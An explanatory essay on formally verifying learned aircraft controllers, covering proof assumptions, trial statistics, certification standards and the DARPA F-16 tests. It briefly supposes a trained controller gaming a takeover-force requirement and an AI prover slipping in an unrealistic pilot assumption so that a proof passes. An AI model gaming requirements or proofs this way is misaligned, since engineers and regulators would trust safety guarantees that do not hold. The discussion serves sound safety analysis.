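□(*safe* ∨ *override cancelled*)

If a person can cancel the override, the proof does not cover what happens after they cancel. The team property that lets an unreliable sensor stay active if the pilot disagrees has the same limitation. Preventing the person from cancelling keeps the guarantee, but the override will then sometimes stop someone who is right.

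## What a proof leaves uncovered

A proof about a learned controller is a conditional statement. The hazard does not occur if

- the model contains every behaviour of the real system,
- the specification rules out the hazard, and
- the deployed system is the one that the engineers verified.

If any of these conditions fails, the proof is still correct mathematics, but it no longer supports a conclusion about the real system.

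Let R be the set of runs that the deployed system can produce, M the runs of the model, Φ the runs that meet the specification and H the runs in which the hazard occurs. The argument is then:

if R ⊆ M, M ⊆ Φ and Φ ∩ H = ∅, then R ∩ H = ∅.

A model checker proves only that every behaviour in the model satisfies the specification (M ⊆ Φ). Engineers have to use measurements and inspections to support the claim that the model includes every behaviour of the real system (R ⊆ M). They have to use their own judgement of the hazard to support the claim that the specification allows no hazardous behaviour (Φ ∩ H = ∅). In the first copilot model, for example, the pilot answered every warning. A real flight with a silent pilot was outside that model, so the proof didn't cover it.

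Engineers can sometimes quantify their uncertainty about a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a proof that covers n steps, with a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a flight of 600 steps and an ε of 0.0001, this is 0.94, so even a proof that allows no violations leaves a risk of up to 6 per cent. Reducing that risk to 0.1 per cent would require an ε of about 1.7 in a million, which only data about the real system can justify.

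### How many trials an assumption needs

Suppose a proof assumes that pilots fail to respond to fewer than one warning in 1,000. Engineers run n trials in a simulator, and the pilots respond every time. If the true probability of no response were p, this clean record would have a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

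because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent. Supporting a rate below 0.001 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and more if a pilot ever fails to respond:

| Missed responses | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles, which is accurate, but only with 63 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the same record supports an upper limit of three failures per million miles. They add that even this limit may stop holding if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

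The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 pilots complete 100 trials each, and silence depends mainly on the pilot's habits, the 3,000 trials provide little more information than 30 independent ones. Even if none of the 30 pilots habitually ignores warnings, the upper bound on the share of pilots who do is still 9.5 per cent. Pilots in an experiment about warnings may also respond better than usual because they expect a warning.

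Engineers need less data if they assume less. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system for all of them. *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) similarly argues that physical models have to be accurate but not exact. For the air taxi, "the GPS error grows by at most 2 metres per second" is easier to defend than a full probability distribution of GPS errors. But it is still a claim about the world, and a jammed receiver could make it false.

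Ammann's example of a useful approximation is the simulation in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. The hardest part to model was the contact between the soft rubber and the ball, which the simulation represents with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, which is evidence that the simulation is usually close to reality. But the simulation has no certified error bound, and a safety proof requires the model to hold in every case. Ammann therefore recommends a run-time monitor that switches to a backup controller when observations depart from the model.

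### A correct proof of the wrong property

Engineers often use machine learning where they can't write down what the system should do. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe calls a requirement an actionable specification if it is precise enough to use in building and checking a system. Nobody has such a specification for recognizing a hummingbird in a photograph, even with gigabytes of examples.

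Researchers can, however, specify that small changes to an image x₀ must not change the label that a network N gives it:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀).

Suppose the image x₀ shows a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and the network labels it "clear". If the network also labels every similar image "clear", the proof succeeds and the aircraft may land on the vehicle. Goodloe thinks many research projects verify the same few properties because there are few actionable specifications for learned components.

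One remedy is to write the requirement for a larger part of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole car even if they can't define correct object detection. The air taxi's requirement could be that it never descends below 10 metres unless lidar measurements show that the pad is flat. This requirement doesn't need a definition of a damaged vehicle, but it relies on the lidar.

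Training can make a poor specification worse. Under Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues cite, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, the takeover requirement is that the driver's turning force on the wheel must reach 1.5 newton metres within 8 seconds. A controller trained to satisfy it could learn to jerk the wheel so that the driver produces the force by resisting. The requirement would then be met in every run, even if the driver was not ready to take over.

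### Changes after verification

Further learning can void a proof by changing a single weight. The earlier two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), stayed within its limit of 0.75 for inputs up to 1. If an update reduces the weight on the second neuron's output from 1 to 0.4, y reaches 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 at x = 1, which is above the limit. Goodloe notes that civil aviation engineers analyze safety whenever they change the system. A controller that learns during flight would need a new check after every update.

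A proof can also stop applying when the network hasn't changed. If engineers verified the lidar robot for sensor errors of up to 0.05, and a replacement sensor has errors of up to 0.08, some of its readings fall outside the verified set.

Rounding is harder to notice. Consider this network, with x between 0 and 3:

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, y equals x and never exceeds 3. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 16,777,219 are two apart, so a computer rounds that value to 16,777,220. An input of 3 then gives an output of 4, which would break a limit of 3.5. Weights this large are unusual, but much smaller rounding errors matter when an output is very close to its limit. The verifier's own calculations can have the same problem unless it rounds every bound outwards.

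Verification tools can also contain ordinary programming errors, as the copilot project's translator and NASA's monitor generator did. If a neural network verifier returns a wrong counterexample, engineers can discover the mistake by running the network on that input, but a wrong verdict of "safe" comes with no input to test. A good safeguard is to make the verifier output a proof that a separate program can check. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker.

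Even a correct proof about the right software may not apply to a particular machine. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof and has no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. An airline could compare a digital fingerprint of the installed network with that of the verified one. This would catch the wrong file but not a faulty chip, so Dickson concludes that such proofs also need continuous physical inspections.

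### What complexity theory rules out

Some proofs would take too long to compute. Marzari and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every network could also be used to solve a large class of difficult problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

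A network can represent such a list. Give it one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Inputs between 0 and 1 have no meaning here, so the network also adds ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) for each variable a. This term reaches its maximum of 0.5 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. With m clauses and n variables, the total can reach m + n/2 only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches this value could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

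In this network, each solution of the 3-SAT problem corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so counting the unsafe inputs means counting the solutions. This is #P-hard, and therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. Marzari and colleagues report the same difficulty for exact methods that map all of a network's unsafe inputs.

Until October 2026, researchers could derive a stronger lower bound on verification time by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The network above has one input per variable, so verification would also take exponential time in the number of inputs. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an AI-written proof, and Anthropic followed with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

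Lower bounds that assumed ETH have lost their support, but as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this doesn't make them false. NP-hardness and #P-hardness stand because they follow from constructions like the one above, not from ETH.

The new algorithms will not speed up verification in practice either. Fortnow points out that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT would probably add too many as well. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

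Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no method can be fast for all systems, but engineers need a verdict only on the controller they want to use. Real networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case, as the ACAS Xu results showed. If the verification tool runs out of time, engineers have to treat the requirement as unproved.

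### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use verification for far more capable AI systems. In their proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, a verifier checks the system against a safety specification, using a mathematical model of the world. They argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems, and compare AI with early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

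Dickson replies that structural engineers' models only estimate failure, and that no engineered system has a formal guarantee about its behaviour in the physical world. Engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they did not prove that the lander would land. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

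Martinez Suñe objects that the guarantee in guaranteed safe AI is a limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero. That is fair, but a limit of 1 per cent still depends on the world model. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replies under Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable.

Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. Omohundro would instead let a DNA synthesis machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could then prove that the machine follows the list, but the board would remain responsible for what is on it. Ammann suggests allowing a virus only if none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would not require simulating the whole body, but it would reject some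 useful gene therapies.

Another commenter on Dickson's post finds it plausible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But it is much harder even to specify that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server. Similarly, in shared control, "the copilot never misleads the pilot" is harder to specify than "the copilot never changes sensors without consent", because it depends on what the pilot believes as well as what the copilot does.

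Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI suits domains that scientists understand well, and is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out over a large group. Electricity demand may average out over a million customers, for example. By this standard, the approach fits the air taxi's sensors and switching rules much better than its pilot, because one person's response to one warning doesn't average out.

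Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that a model can cover all real behaviour and still be precise enough to prove anything useful. Whether it can depends on the system. Engineers can put useful limits on a train's braking, but nobody has shown how to do the same for human psychology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds adds that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but when a guarantee is conditional, the monitor can check whether its conditions hold.

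The main public programme for this research, from the British funding agency ARIA, began with AI that controls physical systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes a change to a broader toolkit that also covers software and hardware, with a verified firewall as a possible first demonstration. ARIA attributes the change to faster AI progress than it expected, and says it still believes in the programme's vision. It chose the new areas partly because information technology gives quicker feedback. Engineers can also make a model match the real system most easily in software.

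### Proofs written by AI

In 2024, Dickson predicted that AI would give major support to verification only once it was superintelligent, if at all. Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems but saw modelling and specification as the main obstacles. Proving has since advanced quickly. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's refutation of ETH, and the proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step.

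Proofs that take less work to produce would help with several of the problems above. Engineers could verify a network again after every update, or repeat a proof for many different assumptions about the pilot. AI could also search for barrier functions that people can't find by hand. A proof checker is a good way to evaluate such work because, as the ARIA interview points out, an AI system that can pass a set of tests by exploiting them still has to prove its result for every case.

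However, the checker doesn't test whether the statement is the one people wanted. When OpenAI published its proof, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result. The statement was correct, but it gave a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The difference is harmless in that case because both bounds refute ETH. But in a proof about the copilot, an AI system could make a difficult requirement provable by assuming that the pilot answers every warning within one step. The checker would accept the proof, even though the model would again exclude a pilot who doesn't answer.

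Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must review carefully. AI can help with this review, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could find cases where two possible specifications give different answers. If the controller flies an aircraft, a pilot could look at such a case and say which answer is right.

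AI can also write the models, but the numbers in them still have to be measured. Running 3,000 ten-minute trials of pilots' responses in a simulator takes 500 hours, however quickly a computer can write the proof that uses the result.

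## How verification evidence is used in certification and flight testing

Before an aircraft with a learned controller can carry passengers, the developers must convince a regulator that the controller is safe. For conventional software, they normally follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators both accept. It sorts software into levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (none), and requires more evidence when that effect is more severe.

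### Why trained weights don't fit the standard

Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the copilot may change sensors only if the pilot agrees and the recommended sensor is reliable. Engineers need three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each condition true alone. If a programmer wrote "or" instead of "and", two of the three tests would fail.

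A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition. Its behaviour depends on the weights, and no single weight traces to a requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that one test can exercise the whole network. The faulty two-neuron network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) − 0.4 × ReLU(x − 0.5), has an output limit of 0.75. A test at x = 0.75 activates both neurons and gives 0.65, so the network passes with full coverage, but at x = 1 the output is 0.8, which exceeds the limit.

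A neural network verifier would find this fault, and aviation already has a way to accept proofs as evidence. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in 2011, lets engineers replace some tests with formal analysis. They must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that the method is sound, and justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer. Goodloe reports that engineers increasingly use formal tools for certification credit, which means the regulator counts the results towards the required evidence.

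However, DO-333 doesn't supply the missing requirement. Engineers can write one for a collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu because, as Goodloe notes, they know how to build such a system by conventional means. They usually can't write one for a camera that has to recognize a damaged vehicle on a landing pad. Morris and Brat (2025) write in *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance* that conventional software has an established path to certification, but that it isn't clear whether one exists for systems with AI.

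### An assurance case for a learned vehicle

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted an existing method for building such cases, AMLAS, to reinforcement learning. They demonstrated the result, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal within 250 steps, before its energy runs out. It has six stages:

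1. *Safety scoping.* A hazard analysis produces the requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.
2. *Requirements for the controller.* Engineers translate the system's requirements into requirements for the learned part. This vehicle needs no translation because the controller drives alone. In shared operation, engineers would have to separate what the controller must do from what they expect of the person.
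3. *Data management.* The team writes plans for training, internal testing and verification. The developers don't see the verification plan, so they can't tune the controller to it.
4. *Learning.* The vehicle earns a reward for getting closer to the goal and loses 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal 60.2 per cent of the time.
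5. *Verification.* A separate team runs its own tests and uses model checking.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers test the controller inside the complete system and log its errors.

In stage 5, the verification team ran 500 trials with random layouts and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It then used another 5,000 trials to estimate the probabilities in a Markov chain, which it analysed with the model checker PRISM:

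| | Requirement | Random layouts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 in any mission | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hits the obstacle | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3 instead of deploying it.

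The passing results are weaker evidence than they look. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 56.5 to 65.1, so the true rate could be below 60. Showing that a true rate of 60.8 per cent exceeds 60 would take about 10,000 trials. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the table gives averages across missions. If a quarter of the missions spent 47 steps in the zones and the rest spent 5, the average would still be 15.5.

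Model checking also adds little here. COOL-MC calculated its chain from a known MDP and the network's choices, whereas this team estimated its chain by counting what happened in its trials. The vehicle loses one unit of energy per step, so each state in the chain can occur at only one time step. If the chain keeps every energy level, its probability of reaching the goal equals the share of the 5,000 trials that reached it. The team could use the chain to answer other questions, such as how risky it is to pass close to the obstacle with half the energy left. But the states don't include the distance to the goal, so a vehicle that has almost arrived can be in the same state as one that still has far to go.

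The published formulas also appear to swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Read literally, the formulas require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint, but a certifier should not accept the formulas as printed.

### Rules and standards in late 2026

Neither of the two main Western regulators has finished binding rules specifically for machine learning in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closer, proposing detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07) in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

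EASA's first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says reinforcement learning will follow. The proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. Reinforcement learning does appear in a draft guidance paper that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June. Such papers aren't binding, but Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA can use them to set conditions for individual projects.

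The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aircraft systems with machine learning. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first edition covers only levels C and D. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. Once published, the standard won't be binding unless a regulator adopts it, but regulators could accept it as a way to show compliance, as they do with DO-178C.

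The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap sets out a strategy but creates no new rules, so applicants must still follow existing regulations, and the FAA settles new questions project by project. One of its first cases was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes every decision, and agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. (Cofer, a co-author of the paper, works for Collins.) The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can check its outputs against the algorithm's correct answers. A controller trained by reinforcement learning often has no such reference.

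The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses on the development process instead of the finished product. The agency wants measurements of the deployed network, such as its expected error and how much a small change in input changes its output. Neural network verifiers can bound that change over a whole range of inputs, while tests can only sample it. Formal evidence would therefore suit the FAA's approach, and EASA is exploring it as an acceptable method.

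### Systems that keep learning

Neither EASA nor the FAA is ready to approve a safety-related system that learns in flight. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposal does not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers have to train offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, and will start with learned AI. Its roadmap, quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, says that learning systems may need new regulations, active monitoring or repeated certification. Under the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard, engineers verify a trained model before they install it, which doesn't suit a model that changes in service.

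Under these limits, developers of the air taxi's learning copilot would have to freeze what it had learned before each flight. If each of an airline's 1,000 pilots trained a personal version, the airline would have 1,000 versions to control. A proof that leaves the learned choice open would help, because it would cover every version that keeps to the fixed rules.

### What regulators ask about the pilot

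EASA's questions about the human partner are the most detailed. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems need little or no human intervention in real time. A copilot that only warns and recommends is therefore Level 1. The five-second switch probably moves it to Level 2, because it lets the copilot change sensors when the pilot does not answer.

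EASA asks how developers have dealt with training, alerts, override and recovery, and whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal situations. It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. These questions don't set a minimum response rate, but a proof often needs one. In the small copilot example, the 5 per cent limit holds only if the pilot acts on at least 79 warnings in 100. The developer would have to measure how often pilots act on warnings and defend the result.

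The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against rules that give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. A strict version of this position would forbid the five-second switch, so the aircraft would keep using a faulty sensor whenever the pilot failed to respond.

The FAA holds designers and developers accountable for AI and warns against treating it as a person. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that applicants will have to show that people can understand or oversee the AI's decisions. SAE and EUROCAE's draft standard deals mainly with the machine-learning component. EUROCAE's separate report on human factors is also still a draft.

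### An AI agent at the controls of an F-16

Military test programmes can fly experimental systems long before a civil regulator would approve them for passengers. In July 2026, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (DARPA, 2026). DARPA and the US Air Force had already flown an AI agent in a dogfight, but in a one-of-a-kind research jet. The new programme, VENOM, converts standard F-16s.

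The announcement describes three safety measures: a pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent, a switch changes between human and AI control, and the added equipment leaves the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing, meaning the pilot supervises and can intervene but doesn't approve each action.

DARPA doesn't say how engineers verified or trained the agent. It gives no limits on height, speed or manoeuvres, and it doesn't report how many flights there were or how often pilots took control. It also doesn't say whether Auto GCAS, the system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, was active. The programme may have strong evidence that it keeps confidential, but outsiders can't assess it. DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether people can trust it.

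One important requirement is simple enough to prove without analysing the agent:

□(*switch* = pilot ⟹ ○ *control* = pilot)

The proof covers only the switch and the equipment around it, so it would hold for every agent the programme tests. It doesn't show that the pilot will use the switch in time. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft travels 500 metres in the two seconds a pilot might need to notice a problem and react.

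### Proof or supervised testing

The case for requiring formal evidence is strongest where a failure could kill many people. Aviation's "extremely improbable" category means less than once in a billion hours, as 120magl notes. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years without a failure to support that figure by testing alone. The same fleet would need about five weeks without a failure to support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. An update to the controller could also make much of the earlier test record irrelevant, whereas engineers can often repeat a proof quickly.

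Another weakness of supervised testing is that the accident record reflects the pilot's corrections as well as the agent's performance. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the pilot catches 99 in 100. Together they have one accident every 100,000 hours, but without the pilot there would be one every 1,000 hours. Some developers want to reduce supervision. An executive at a company that makes counter-drone weapons describes people starting inside the decision loop and eventually moving outside it (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*).

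However, a rule requiring proof of everything would exclude most systems that use cameras, or encourage developers to prove whatever is easiest. Trials are also the only way to learn how pilots respond, and they can reveal hazards missing from the specification. In the delivery-vehicle example, 250 trials near the obstacle exposed a problem that did not appear in the model of an average mission.

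Another suggestion is to license learned systems the way authorities license pilots. Goodloe doubts that an exam would be enough, because a pilot's licence also relies on maturity and supervised experience, and nobody knows how to assess these in a machine.

A reasonable rule would require proofs for the parts engineers can specify precisely, such as the division of authority, the switch between pilot and software, and any fallback. Developers would then use supervised trials to test the pilot's response and the system's perception. For a level D function like the altitude adviser, good tests may be enough, because the pilot can reject a poor suggestion with little consequence. Approval based on supervised flights should apply only to supervised operation, so an operator that wants to remove the pilot would need new evidence.
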